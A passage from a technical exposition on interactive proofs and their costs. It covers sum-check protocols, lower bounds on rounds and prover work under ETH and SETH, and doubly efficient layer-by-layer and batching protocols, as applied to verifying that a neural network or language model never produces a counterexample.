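where d is the largest degree in any one variable. In practice this is tiny, because the field has more than 2^n elements. For a 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses, the degrees of all the variables add up to at most 12,000, so the error is at most 12,000 / 2^1000, or about 10^−297.

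The verifier has to draw from the whole field. If it drew only 0s and 1s, a prover hiding a single counterexample could tell the truth about every group of inputs that does not contain it. The verifier would then catch the lie only by drawing the counterexample bit by bit, with a chance of 1 in 2^n, which is no better than testing one random input. Over a large field, the true polynomial, whose sum is 1, and the prover's false one, whose sum is 0, differ at almost every point, so nearly every draw exposes the lie.

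### How the work divides

The verifier does little computation. In each round it reads the coefficients of a polynomial, at most d + 1 of them, and evaluates the polynomial at three points. At the end it evaluates g once, which takes about as many field operations as C has gates. For the formula with 1,000 variables, the whole conversation contains roughly 13,000 coefficients of about 1,000 bits each, or 1.6 megabytes.

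The protocol spares the verifier the work of an exhaustive check, but the prover still has to do it. A polynomial of degree d is determined by its values at d + 1 points, so the prover finds g1 by computing d + 1 sums with 2^(n−1) terms each. The sums in each later round have half as many terms as those in the round before, so the total is about (d + 1) × 2^n evaluations of g. This is the same as the exhaustive check, apart from the factor d + 1 and the time spent on field arithmetic.

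Knowing in advance that the claim is true doesn't help the prover. In the example, a prover that knows the formula is unsatisfiable also knows that g1(0) and g1(1) are 0. But the verifier asked about g1(3), and its value of −12 depends on the formula's values at inputs other than 0 and 1. An easy formula doesn't help this prover either. The first two clauses force x to be true and the last two force it to be false, which proves that no assignment works, yet Czerner and colleagues point out that the classical provers take exponential time even in the best case.

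The claim that no counterexample exists is in coNP, but the prover needs the power of #P to answer the verifier's questions. The protocol proves the exact number of counterexamples, which is more than the claim requires. *From Proof Complexity to Circuit Complexity via Interactive Protocols* (Arteche, Khaniki and colleagues, 2024) calls it a well-known open problem whether another protocol could prove coNP claims using a prover with only the power of coNP.

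### Deep circuits and high degrees

For a formula made of clauses, the degree of g in a variable is at most the number of clauses that contain that variable. In a circuit, the degree can grow exponentially with the number of layers. An AND gate multiplies two polynomials, which adds their degrees, so the degree in x can double if both inputs depend on x. After D layers of gates, it can reach 2^D. The circuit for a deep network has far more layers of gates than the network has layers of neurons, because each addition or multiplication takes several layers of gates. With 300 layers of gates, the first message could need 2^300 coefficients, too many to send or read.

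One remedy is to replace every power of x with x. This doesn't change the polynomial's value on any 0/1 input, because x² = x when x is 0 or 1. The honest prover's first message, 2X − 2X², becomes 2X − 2X, which is zero. If every variable has degree at most 1, the values on 0/1 inputs determine the whole polynomial. So when the universal claim is true, the fully reduced polynomial is zero everywhere, and one evaluation at a random point would be enough to check it. But the verifier has no fast way to reduce g, because multiplying out the brackets can take exponential time.

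Couillard and colleagues therefore make the reduction part of the conversation. Suppose the prover claims that the reduced polynomial has the value k at x = a, with the other variables already fixed. The exchange then has four steps:

1. The prover sends the unreduced polynomial in x, q(X).
2. The verifier reduces it to (1 − X)q(0) + Xq(1), which has degree 1 and agrees with q at 0 and 1.
3. The verifier checks that this has the value k at X = a.
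4. The verifier draws a random r and continues with the claim that the unreduced polynomial has the value q(r) at x = r.

Their protocol does this for every variable at every AND or OR gate, so no message has degree above 2. It starts at the output gate and replaces each claim about a gate with claims about the gates that feed into it. If a gate feeds several others, the verifier merges the resulting claims into one. The verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 4n|C| / |F|.

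For a circuit with a billion gates and n = 320, that probability is below 10^−83. The number of rounds is a bigger worry, because the analysis allows for up to 2n|C| random checks, or 640 billion. That number is polynomial in the size of the circuit, as the theorem requires, but too large to be practical.

The other remedy is to prove the circuit's output one layer at a time, using a method from Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The prover and verifier start with a claim about the output and use a sum-check protocol to reduce it to a claim about the layer below, repeating this until they reach the input. Each sum-check uses a polynomial that describes only one layer of gates, so high degrees never build up. For a circuit of depth D and size T with a regular layout, the verifier's time is about D times a power of log T, plus the time to read the input (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Towards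 a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*). A circuit for the exhaustive check contains 2^n copies of C and a tree of adders to count the counterexamples. Its size is exponential in n, but its depth is only about n more than that of C. The verifier's time therefore stays polynomial, but the prover still has to evaluate all 2^n copies.

### From coNP to PSPACE

A universal claim contains a single "for all", so a single sum is enough to check it. Problems in PSPACE can alternate between "for all" and "there is". For example, the first player in a board game has a winning strategy if there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move, and so on until the first player wins. A formula that alternates in this way is called a quantified Boolean formula. Shamir's proof that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof turns each "there is" into a sum and each "for all" into a product.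 The formula is true exactly when the resulting number is not zero.

Products bring back the problem of high degrees. Each "for all" multiplies two copies of the polynomial, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1, so the degree can double. *Interactive proofs* describes how to reduce the degree between one quantifier and the next, which takes about n² extra rounds. The final number can also be as large as 2^(2^n), and the prover has to choose a prime that doesn't divide it, because otherwise a true formula would appear to be false.

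This generality makes the prover much slower. Chen and colleagues give the honest prover's running time in the classical protocol as 2^Ω(S log S) for a computation that uses memory S, which means at least 2 to the power of some constant times S log S. They call the classical proof systems completely impractical for this reason. Proving the universal claim this way would be a mistake, because it treats the exhaustive check as an arbitrary computation instead of a sum. If one run of C needs a million bits of memory, S log S is about 20 million, whereas the exponent in the direct sum-check is n, or 320 for the 40-character message. Both running times are infeasible, but the first is far larger.

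### Why the conversation has to be long

The sum-check protocol takes one round per variable. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, describe a way to reduce the number of rounds by handling several variables at once. Eight bits have 256 possible settings, so a single variable that ranges over 256 field elements can replace them. With 320 input bits, this reduces the number of rounds from 320 to 40, but each message becomes much longer, because writing one of the original bits as a polynomial in the new variable can take degree 255. To keep the messages polynomial in length, the protocol can group only about log n variables at a time, so the number of rounds falls by a factor of about log n.

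A constant number of rounds would almost certainly be too few. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved in 1987 that if every problem in coNP had a constant-round interactive proof, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy sorts problems by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in their definitions. NP and coNP make up the first level, and the second level includes the problem of repairing a leaking model. After such a collapse, every problem in the hierarchy would belong to the second level, but theorists generally believe that each level contains problems that the levels below it do not.

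The proof first reduces the constant-round conversation to two messages, in which the verifier sends a random string r and the prover replies. This is possible because a prover's message and the random string that follows it can be swapped. The verifier sends many random strings first, and the prover must then find one message that works for most of them. With enough strings, such a message almost never exists for a false claim.

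Now take a second-level question: is there an x such that a certain property holds for all y? For a fixed x, the part about all y is a coNP claim, so by assumption it has a two-message proof. Repeating that proof makes the error smaller than 1 in 2^n, where n is the length of x. One can also arrange for the verifier never to reject a true claim. There are then two cases:

- If some x has the property, then for every r there is an x with a convincing reply.
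- If no x has it, each x has a convincing reply for fewer than 1 in 2^n of the strings r. There are only 2^n possible x, so at least one r is left for which no x has a convincing reply.

The original question therefore has the same answer as "for every r, is there an x with a convincing reply?" This swaps the order of "there is" and "for all". If this swap were possible for every second-level question, all the higher levels would collapse into the second.

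This argument doesn't rule out the sum-check protocol, because reducing a proof to two messages requires a longer random string for every extra round. Selman and Sengupta (2004), in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapse the Exponential Hierarchy*, show that m messages of length l can be reduced to two if the verifier's random string grows to about l^(m−1) bits. That length is polynomial when m is constant, but astronomical when m is in the hundreds. They also prove that if coNP had interactive proofs with only a power of log n rounds, a similar hierarchy of exponential-time problems would collapse, which is considered unlikely. Neither paper settles whether a number of rounds between a power of log n and roughly n / log n would be enough.

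Many circuits have a single-message proof if the message may be very long. *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) constructs a proof of about 2^(n/2) bits for circuits whose depth grows more slowly than n. The prover splits the input bits into two halves, counts the counterexamples for each setting of the first half, and encodes all 2^(n/2) counts in one long polynomial. The verifier checks the polynomial at a random point, reads off the counts and adds them up, which also takes about 2^(n/2) steps. This construction disproved a conjecture that constant-round proofs could not do significantly better than trying every input. For n = 320, however, the message would have more than 10^48 bits. Goldreich and colleagues conjecture that any constant-round proof of the number of satisfying assignments must be at least exponentially long, and Williams considers his result far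 from disproving that.

The minimum number of bits the prover must send in total depends on whether the verifier keeps its coin tosses secret. In the sum-check protocol it doesn't, because it sends each random draw to the prover. Goldreich and Håstad proved that if the prover sends only b bits in a proof where the verifier reveals its coin tosses, a randomised algorithm can decide the claim without a prover in roughly 2^(b log b) time or less. So if 3-SAT takes exponential time even for randomised algorithms, the prover in such a proof must send at least about n / log n bits.

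If the verifier keeps its coin flips secret, a single bit from the prover is sometimes enough. For example, a prover can show that two graphs differ by more than the labelling of their nodes by taking a version of Marla's taste test. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson show that such short answers are unlikely to be enough for NP-complete problems, such as whether C has a counterexample. If a constant number of rounds and about log n bits from the prover were always enough to prove that a counterexample exists, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Their theorem doesn't give the same limit for proving that no counterexample exists, so a proof of that with secret coins and very short answers remains possible in principle.

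The limit on rounds would also disappear if a small circuit could compute the honest prover's answers. The prover could send only that circuit, and the verifier could then run the conversation alone, using the circuit to answer its own questions. The verifier wouldn't need to trust the circuit, because the sum-check protocol catches false answers whatever produces them. Arteche and colleagues build a proof system on this idea, in which a short proof is the same thing as a small circuit for the prover. This would work for every true universal claim only if #P-complete counting problems had small circuits.

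## The least an honest prover must spend

The honest prover in the sum-check protocol does about as much work as an exhaustive check. Another protocol might require less work, but no protocol can make the honest prover much faster than the best algorithm that decides the claim, because running the prover and verifier together also decides the claim.

### Running both sides on one computer

*The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1994) uses this argument in a lemma. A single computer takes a claim and runs the honest prover's and the verifier's programs together, tossing the coins for both and passing the messages between them. It answers "true" if the verifier accepts and "false" if not.

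If the claim is true, completeness makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3. If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, because soundness applies to every possible prover, including the honest prover's program run on a claim it wasn't designed to handle. If the program runs longer than true claims need, the computer can stop it and answer "false". Repeating the run makes errors as rare as one likes.

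If the honest prover for a coNP-complete problem ran in polynomial time, running the prover and verifier together would put that problem, and therefore all of coNP, in BPP. Swapping the answers "true" and "false" would then put NP in BPP too. Czerner and colleagues point out that most theorists believe NP is not contained in BPP, which is why the classical protocols allow the prover exponential time.

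The argument needs soundness against only one prover, the honest prover's own program. Many practical proof systems rely on cryptography and are sound only against provers with limited computing power. The same lower bound applies to these systems, because a fast honest prover is one of those provers.

### From "not polynomial" to exponential

Even if NP is not in BPP, the honest prover might need only slightly more than polynomial time, so a stronger bound needs a stronger conjecture. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane proposed in 2001, states that for some constant ε > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case. Because the joint run is randomised, the argument here needs the randomised version of ETH, which also covers algorithms that use random bits and occasionally err.

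Wurm's clause-counting network extends this bound to neural networks, but the bound may be weaker relative to the network's size, because the network needs two nodes for each clause. A formula with 1,000 variables can have up to 1.3 billion different clauses of three literals. The number of possible clauses grows like n³, so a time of 2^(εn) might be exponential only in the cube root of the network's size.

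The sparsification lemma, also due to Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane, solves this. For any δ > 0, it splits a 3-SAT formula into at most 2^(δn) formulas on the same variables, each with at most cn clauses, where c depends only on δ. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the new ones is, and the splitting takes about 2^(δn) steps. The bound for networks then follows by contradiction:

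1. Let δ = ε/3. Suppose that some protocol's honest prover and verifier together need at most 2^(δn) steps on every true universal claim about a network with n inputs and at most (4 + 2c)n + 1 further nodes.
2. Take any 3-SAT formula with n variables and split it into at most 2^(δn) sparse formulas.
3. Build Wurm's network for each sparse formula. Run the prover and verifier together on the claim that the output never reaches the number of clauses, repeating each run about n times to suppress errors.
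4. The original formula is unsatisfiable exactly when all these claims are true.

The whole procedure takes about 2^(2δn) steps times a polynomial. For large n this is less than 2^(εn), which contradicts the randomised ETH. For infinitely many n, there must therefore be a network of size proportional to n for which the universal claim is true but the prover and verifier together need more than 2^(δn) steps to prove it. The verifier runs in polynomial time, so the prover does nearly all of this work. Each step of this argument is standard, but neither Wurm nor Czerner and colleagues combine them in this way.

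Nobody knows the value of ε, so the bound is of little use for any particular n. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the prover would need at least 10^30 steps, but with δ = 0.01 the bound is only about 1,000 steps.

Restricting a network to d inputs makes verification only slightly easier. The exponent in the running time of Froese and colleagues' algorithm grows with d, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that this is unavoidable under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). For any fixed number of layers greater than one, no algorithm running in time ρ(d) × N^o(d) can decide whether the output is ever positive. Here N is the length of the network's description, ρ is any function, and o(d) is any function that grows more slowly than d. If the network can be deep, verification is hard even with a single input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural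 Networks* (2026) encodes all the variables of a formula in one real number between 0 and 1, and proves coNP-completeness for networks only three neurons wide.

### What the argument assumes

The joint run needs everything that the prover uses. If the prover has auxiliary knowledge, such as a certificate saved when the network was designed, a computer given only the network cannot imitate the prover. The argument then shows only that the certificate must be hard to find. A prover that already has one may work fast, so the time it needs can depend on how the network was built.

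In principle, the extra knowledge could even be the same for all networks of a given size. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) considers what would follow if certain hard algebraic problems had small circuits. One of these problems is computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant, which is #P-complete. If such circuits existed, the prover could send circuits that depend only on n to convince a verifier that a 3-SAT formula with at most cn clauses is unsatisfiable. In one version, the verifier then runs the sum-check protocol on its own, as in the proof system of Arteche and colleagues. Someone would have to find the circuit only once for each n. But a small circuit of this kind would also yield a small circuit that decides 3-SAT for such formulas, so this approach fails if ETH holds for circuits as well as for algorithms.

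The argument also assumes that the honest prover succeeds on every true claim. If it may fail on some networks, the joint run decides only the claims about the others, which may be easy. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian that makes it less likely that hard networks are rare and depend on exactly chosen weights. Even if a little random noise is added to every weight and bias, no verifier that always gives the right answer can run in expected polynomial time unless NP is in BPP. However, an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added, so the result doesn't show whether training produces hard networks.

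Finally, the conjectures could be false. If 3-SAT had a fast algorithm, the verifier could decide the universal claim without a prover.

### Is proving harder than deciding?

Running the prover and verifier together decides the claim, so proving it takes at least about as much work as deciding it. Bellare and Goldwasser asked whether being able to decide claims is also enough to prove them. They limit the honest prover to polynomial time but give it an oracle, which instantly answers any yes-or-no question of the kind being proved. They call an interactive proof with such a prover competitive. Czerner and colleagues later used "competitive" to compare a prover's running time with that of a particular algorithm on the same instance.

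An honest prover can construct a proof for an NP-complete problem using only an oracle that decides the problem. In Bollig's small network with the threshold at 16, the prover can ask whether some counterexample starts with the bit 1, fix that bit according to the answer, and ask about the next one. After eight questions it has 11110000, which is the input (15, 0). An oracle is also enough for #P-complete counting problems, because the sums that the verifier asks for in the sum-check protocol reduce to counting problems the oracle can solve.

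Nobody knows whether an honest prover for a coNP-complete problem can manage with only the ability to decide that problem. The sum-check prover has to count solutions, and in the four-clause example, no obvious series of yes-or-no questions about satisfiability gives the polynomials the verifier asks for. Bellare and Goldwasser discussed this gap in 1994, Arteche and colleagues still called the question open in 2024, and it appears to remain open. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* finds the same difference between deciding and counting in networks three neurons wide, where the universal decision problem is coNP-complete and counting the zeros on a grid of inputs is #P-complete.

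A positive answer would mean that once a verification tool had found that no counterexample exists, the prover could generate its responses by running the tool polynomially many more times. Some of those runs might take much longer than the original one, because the new inputs could be harder. A positive answer would also provide a way to check satisfiability solvers. Bellare and Goldwasser show that if both a problem and its complement have competitive proofs, the problem has a program checker, which tests a program's answer on one input by running the same program on other inputs. Satisfiability already has a competitive proof, so only the one for unsatisfiability is missing.

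There is some evidence that being able to decide a problem is not always enough to prove its answers efficiently. Bellare and Goldwasser prove that if NEE is not contained in BPEE, some problem in NP has no competitive interactive proof. NEE and BPEE are defined like NP and BPP, but allow double-exponential time, about 2^(c·2^n) steps, instead of polynomial time. The proof is a more elaborate version of the joint run.

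The proof starts from a problem in NEE but not in BPEE. Its questions are padded with so many zeros that only about log n strings of length up to n could have the answer "yes". Suppose that this padded problem had a competitive proof. A computer without the oracle could then run the prover and the verifier together. Whenever the prover queries its oracle about a string without the right padding, the answer is "no". For the remaining log n or so strings, the computer can try every combination of answers, because there are only polynomially many. One combination is correct, so the verifier accepts a true claim. It almost never accepts a false one, because soundness holds whatever answers the prover receives from its oracle. The padded problem would therefore be in BPP, which contradicts the assumption that the original problem is not in BPEE.

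The same construction gives a problem in coNP under the same assumption. But a problem with so few "yes" instances is very unlikely to be coNP-complete, so this does not settle the question for the universal claim.

Number theory offers a more natural candidate for the gap. The number 4 is a square modulo 15, because 7² = 49 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 15, but 2 is not. To prove that x is not a square modulo N, a prover can take a version of Marla's taste test. The verifier secretly sends either a random square or x times a random square, and a prover who can recognise squares can tell which it was. Every known method of proving that x is a square needs the ability to factor N, which may be harder than recognising squares. Bellare and Goldwasser found a competitive proof for the case in which N is a product of a fixed number of different odd primes, but not for general N. A prover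 who already had a square root of x could convince the verifier with a single multiplication, so auxiliary knowledge removes the difficulty here too.

### How close to 2^n?

ETH gives a lower bound of 2^(δn) for some unknown δ, while the sum-check prover needs about 2^n steps. Finer conjectures try to close this gap. They concern k-SAT, in which each clause has k literals, and they differ in who has to do the work. Williams defines them as follows, where o(n) again stands for terms that grow more slowly than n:

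| Conjecture | Whose work it bounds | What it claims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | An algorithm | 3-SAT takes 2^(εn) steps for some ε > 0 | Open |
| Strong ETH (SETH) | An algorithm | k-SAT takes 2^(n−o(n)) steps if k may be arbitrarily large | Open |
| Nondeterministic SETH (NSETH) | A reader of certificates | Refuting unsatisfiable k-SAT formulas takes 2^(n−o(n)) steps | Open |
| Merlin-Arthur and Arthur-Merlin SETH | A verifier with coins, in a constant number of rounds | The same | False |

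Wurm's construction also works with k literals per clause, because each clause's sum is still at most 1. If the randomised version of SETH holds, some networks of polynomial size take almost 2^n steps to decide. An honest prover can't do much better on them, because running the prover and verifier together decides the network. The sum-check prover is therefore close to the best possible on these networks, and counting the counterexamples takes little more time than deciding whether any exist. On easier networks, proving can take much longer than deciding, because a good solver finishes early while the classical prover still sums over every input.

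If NSETH is true, then for the hardest formulas, deterministically checking any certificate takes almost as long as trying all assignments. Williams considers NSETH quite consistent with what is known about proof lengths. *Subcubic Certificates for CFL Reachability* (2021), a paper on certificates for a program analysis problem, notes that refuting NSETH would imply new lower bounds on circuit size, so a refutation would be a major result.

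Williams's single-message proof, which takes about 2^(n/2) steps to check, disproved the versions of NSETH that let the verifier toss coins. The coins are essential because trying all of the roughly 2^(n/2) possible outcomes would take about 2^n steps. Williams also shows that NSETH would fail if there were a slightly faster way to check, without coins, that two polynomials in one variable are equal. The known deterministic method takes about d² steps for polynomials of degree d with circuits of similar size. A method that took d^1.999 steps would be enough to refute NSETH, even if it needed a certificate. Akmal, Chen and colleagues remark in *Improved Merlin-Arthur Protocols for Central Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity* that the failure of the version with coins could count as evidence against NSETH.

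### Which circuits the short proof covers, and who pays

Williams's theorem covers Boolean formulas, and circuits with a bounded number of inputs per gate whose depth grows more slowly than n. Unfolding a circuit of depth D into a formula can produce about 2^D gates, and the proof's length grows as a fixed power of that number. This growth is harmless only if D is small compared with n.

Whether a language model meets this condition depends partly on how many tokens it outputs. Suppose that a transformer reads 100,000 tokens of 16 bits each, so that n is 1.6 million, and that one pass takes 10,000 layers of gates. For a single output token, the circuit is shallow compared with n, although the proof would still have at least 2^800,000 bits. Each further token needs another pass that depends on the previous token, so after 160 tokens the depth reaches n and the theorem no longer gives any saving.

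The theorem's 2^(n/2) bound applies to the length of the message and the verifier's time, but not to the prover's work. *How proofs are prepared at Camelot* (Björklund and Kaski, 2016) works out what the prover has to do. To find the polynomial, the prover needs its values at about 2^(n/2) points, and each value is a sum over the 2^(n/2) settings of half the input bits. The total is about 2^n evaluations, up to polynomial factors. No known algorithm counts the solutions of a formula in c^n steps with c < 2, so producing the proof takes about as much work as finding the count alone by the best known method.

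The prover's work is easy to share because each value can be computed separately. With n = 40, about a million computers could each evaluate the circuit's polynomial about a million times. The verifier repeats one computer's work at a random point, so checking also takes about 2^(n/2) evaluations. If the computers together compute twice as many values as the minimum, anyone can reconstruct the correct polynomial even when some computers fail or return false values, as long as no more than about a quarter of the values are wrong.

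Williams asked whether proving only that a formula is unsatisfiable could take less time than proving how many solutions it has. Akmal and colleagues found a single-message proof of unsatisfiability for k-SAT formulas that takes 2^(n(1/2 − δ/k)) steps for some constant δ > 0, so the saving over 2^(n/2) shrinks toward zero as the clauses get longer. Williams's protocol would work even if the formula contained an arbitrary black box, provided that the verifier could evaluate a polynomial version of the box. Akmal and colleagues also show that no single-message protocol that works in this general setting can be substantially faster than 2^(n/2), so a protocol that beats this bound has to use the formula's internal structure. Their measure of time, too, leaves out the prover's work.

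More rounds reduce the verifier's work further. With c rounds, where c is more than 2, the message length and checking time in Williams's method are both about 2^(n/(c+1)). For n = 320 and seven rounds, this is 2^40, or about a trillion, which ordinary computers can handle. But the prover still needs about 2^320 evaluations, because its first message alone contains about 2^40 values, each a sum of 2^280 terms.

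## Proofs that cost little more than the computation they prove

An honest prover cannot do much less work than the best algorithm that decides the universal claim, but the classical protocols often require far more work than that. Researchers have tried to close this gap in two ways. Some design proofs for any computation of T steps, so that proving the result takes the prover little more than T steps. Others start with a program that decides such claims faster than an exhaustive check, and design a protocol in which the prover's answers come from work the program already does.

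### What "efficient" is measured against

A client who pays a server to run a long computation wants to be sure that the result is correct. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives the full version of a protocol for this, first presented in 2008. Earlier writers had named the all-powerful prover Merlin, after the wizard. Goldwasser and colleagues call theirs a "muggle", the Harry Potter novels' word for a person without magic, because their honest prover has to run in polynomial time.

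An interactive proof is doubly efficient if the honest prover's time is at most polynomial in T, the time the computation takes, and the verifier's time is far below T. Without the condition on the verifier, the verifier could just repeat the computation. Soundness holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. If the computation has to consult a human, the verifier must also ask the human few questions. Chen and colleagues study this setting in *How to Avoid Debate*.

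Both conditions limit running time relative to T, not the length of the question. If the computation is a single run of C, T is about |C| and the prover's work may be practical. If it is the exhaustive check, T is about 2^n × |C|, so a prover can take time exponential in n and still count as efficient. A polynomial bound also allows the prover to take far more than T steps. With n = 40, T is at least 10^12, and a prover that takes T² steps would need at least 10^24.

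### One layer at a time

The layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues works on circuits whose gates add and multiply numbers in a finite field. It gives every gate in a layer a binary label and represents the layer by a polynomial that returns each gate's value at its label. The polynomial is also defined at other points, and its value at any point is a weighted sum over gates in the layer below, so a sum-check can link the two layers.

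A circuit with three gates is enough to show this. Its inputs are 2, 3, 5 and 1. One gate multiplies the first two, another multiplies the last two, and the output gate adds the products, which gives 6 + 5 = 11. If the two products have the labels 0 and 1, the polynomial for the middle layer is M(z) = 6(1 − z) + 5z = 6 − z. If the inputs have the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11, the polynomial for the input layer is

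I(x, y) = 2(1 − x)(1 − y) + 3(1 − x)y + 5x(1 − y) + xy.

The wiring of the circuit connects the two polynomials:

M(z) = e(z, 0) I(0, 0) I(0, 1) + e(z, 1) I(1, 0) I(1, 1).

Here e(z, b) = zb + (1 − z)(1 − b), which is 1 if z and b are the same bit and 0 if they are different bits. Let h(B) stand for e(3, B) I(B, 0) I(B, 1). If the verifier happens to draw 3, 2 and 4, an honest exchange goes like this:

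| Claim | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Draw | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is 11 | M(Z) = 6 − Z | M(0) + M(1) = 11 | Z = 3 | M(3) = 3 |
| M(3) = 3 | h(B) = −30B³ + 37B² + 20B − 12 | h(0) + h(1) = −12 + 15 = 3 | B = 2 | h(2) = −64 |
| h(2) = −64 | I(2, Y) = 8 − 9Y | e(3, 2) × I(2, 0) × I(2, 1) = 8 × 8 × (−1) = −64 | Y = 4 | I(2, 4) = −28 |

The last claim is about the inputs, which the verifier has. The verifier computes I(2, 4) = 6 − 12 − 30 + 8 = −28 and accepts, without having computed either product from the inputs.

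This is more work than running such a small circuit, but the exchange grows very slowly with the size of a layer. A layer with a billion gates needs 30-bit labels. Each gate has two inputs, so the sum-check for that layer runs over two labels and takes about 60 rounds.

The saving depends on a regular layout, in which a short program can compute which gates feed which. Otherwise the verifier would have to read a wiring diagram as long as the computation. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, by Chen and colleagues, restates the protocol for a circuit of depth D and size T. It needs about D log T rounds, and the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most a constant times D log T / |F|, where |F| is the size of the field. Each message is only a few field elements long.

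### The exhaustive check as a circuit

The bounds in the papers on doubly-efficient proofs imply how much computation the exhaustive check of a network would take, though the papers do not calculate it. The check can be written as a circuit with 2^n copies of C side by side, each given a different input. OR gates combine the copies' outputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on for n layers. The final output is 1 if any input is a counterexample and 0 otherwise. The size of this circuit is about 2^n × |C|, but its depth is only about n more than that of C.

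The copies are all identical, so the layout is regular and the verifier reads the description of C only once. It also doesn't have to list the 2^n inputs, because bit j of the input to copy x is the j-th bit of the label x. The polynomial for the input layer is therefore short enough for the verifier to evaluate directly.

This circuit doesn't count the counterexamples, so the field need not have more than 2^n elements. Suppose n = 320 and C has a billion gates in 10,000 layers. The labels then have about 350 bits, and the protocol has 10,320 layers with up to 700 rounds each, or up to about 7 million rounds in total. If each field element takes 128 bits, the prover sends roughly 350 megabytes, and the chance of error is around 10^−32, up to a constant factor. The earlier gate-by-gate protocol could need 640 billion random checks for a circuit of this size.

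An ordinary computer could therefore be the verifier, but the prover still has to evaluate about 2 × 10^105 gates. Checking only whether a counterexample exists, instead of counting all of them, doesn't reduce this number.

The division of work is useful when n is small. Feng and Stiller's audit used 4,096 prompts for each secret, which twelve bits are enough to specify. A company could run all 4,096 and then prove to a regulator that none of them leaked the secret, while the regulator did closer to the work of a single run. The extra computation the company would need beyond the 4,096 runs depends on how much computation it takes to prove one run of a network.

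### Long outputs and deep circuits

Each token a language model writes adds another pass to the depth of the circuit. If one pass takes 10,000 layers of gates, a 1,000-token response takes 10 million. The exchange above would then need about 7 billion rounds and more than 300 gigabytes of messages. The verifier's work is still polynomial but grows in proportion to the length of the response.

For a single prompt, the prover can easily avoid the extra depth by sending the whole response. The verifier then checks that each token follows from the tokens before it. Once the text is fixed, no pass has to wait for another, so all the passes can run in parallel in one shallow circuit. In the exhaustive check, however, the prover would have to send 2^n responses.

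The same difficulty arises for any long computation in which each step depends on the last. A computation with S bits of memory can be rewritten as a circuit of depth about S², but that circuit must track every possible state of the memory. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* notes that the prover then needs 2^O(S) steps. This improves on the classical protocol's 2^Ω(S log S), but it is polynomial in T only if the memory is tiny.

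Later protocols handle long computations directly. In the table below, N is the length of the computation's input. The verifier's time is polynomial in N in every row, and the memory is polynomial in N in every row except the first.

| Protocol | Longest computation covered | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2008) | Polynomial in N, with memory O(log N) | Polynomial in T |
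| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) | N^((log N)^δ), for a small constant δ well below 1/2 | Polynomial in T |
| Berger, Goyal, Hong and Kalai (2025) | N^O(√(log N / log log N)) | T times a polynomial in N |
| Chen, Hong, Kalai and Xi (2026) | N^O(log N) | Polynomial in T |

There was no improvement in the nine years between the second and third rows. Nobody has yet extended these results to every computation that uses polynomial memory, because such a computation can take exponential time.

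### Proving many runs at once

All the later protocols start by splitting up the computation. If a machine runs for a million steps, the prover could send a snapshot of its memory after every thousand steps, which replaces one claim about a million steps with a thousand claims about a thousand steps each. If the original claim is false, at least one of the short claims is false. But a verifier that checked a few of them at random would probably miss a single false claim, and checking them all would save no work.

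The solution is to batch the claims, which means proving many of them together with much less work than proving each one separately. Reingold and colleagues, and later Berger and colleagues, batched whole interactive proofs and used the result as a ready-made component. Chen and colleagues batch the computations themselves, which makes the protocol much simpler.

Suppose that there are k claims, each about a run of T steps, and that λ − 1 snapshots split each run into λ shorter ones. Imagine the snapshots in a table with one row for each run. The table is too long to send, so the protocol proceeds in four steps:

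1. The prover sends a checksum for each column. The checksums are short, but any two different tables with the same checksums differ in more than 2d rows, where d is a number fixed in advance.
2. The prover and verifier apply the whole protocol to the k × λ shorter runs. The verifier doesn't read the table at this point. It ends up with a test that a correct table would pass.
3. The prover shows that the table is close to one that matches the checksums and passes the test. To check this, the verifier needs only about k/d of the rows.
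4. The prover and verifier apply the protocol again to the k/d full-length runs in those rows.

The true table contains the snapshots that the machine would really produce. If one of the k claims is false and no table within d rows of the true one matches the prover's checksums, then every table that does match differs from the true one in more than d rows. The rows chosen in step 3 will then almost certainly expose the lie.

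Otherwise, exactly one such table matches, because two of them would differ in at most 2d rows, too few for both to match. The checksums then commit the prover to that table. In it, each run starts and ends as the prover claimed, so at least one of the shorter runs must be false, and the table almost certainly fails the test from step 2. If it fails, no table close to the true one both matches the checksums and passes the test, so step 3 exposes the lie here as well.

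The protocol calls itself until the runs are short enough to check directly. Chen and colleagues set both λ and d to 2^√(log T), so about √(log T) rounds of splitting reduce the runs to a constant length. The verifier's total time is 2^O(√(log T)) × S², up to smaller factors, which is polynomial in N if T is at most N^O(log N).

For the exhaustive check, this protocol is worse than the layer-by-layer one. With n = 320 and a billion gates, log T is about 350 and λ is about 430,000. Ignoring constants, if a run of C uses a million bits of memory, one set of checksums takes more than 10^17 bits, and the protocol calls itself almost two billion times. The layer-by-layer protocol needs far less because the 2^n copies of C make the circuit wide instead of deep.

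There may be a way past the limit of N^O(log N). Chen and colleagues point out that protocols with ready-made batching could get past it only if a proof of k statements were hardly longer than a proof of one, which seems hard to achieve. They think their direct construction is more promising. But even if it fully succeeded, it would reduce only the verifier's work on the exhaustive check, since the prover would still need at least time T.

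### Provers that follow a better algorithm

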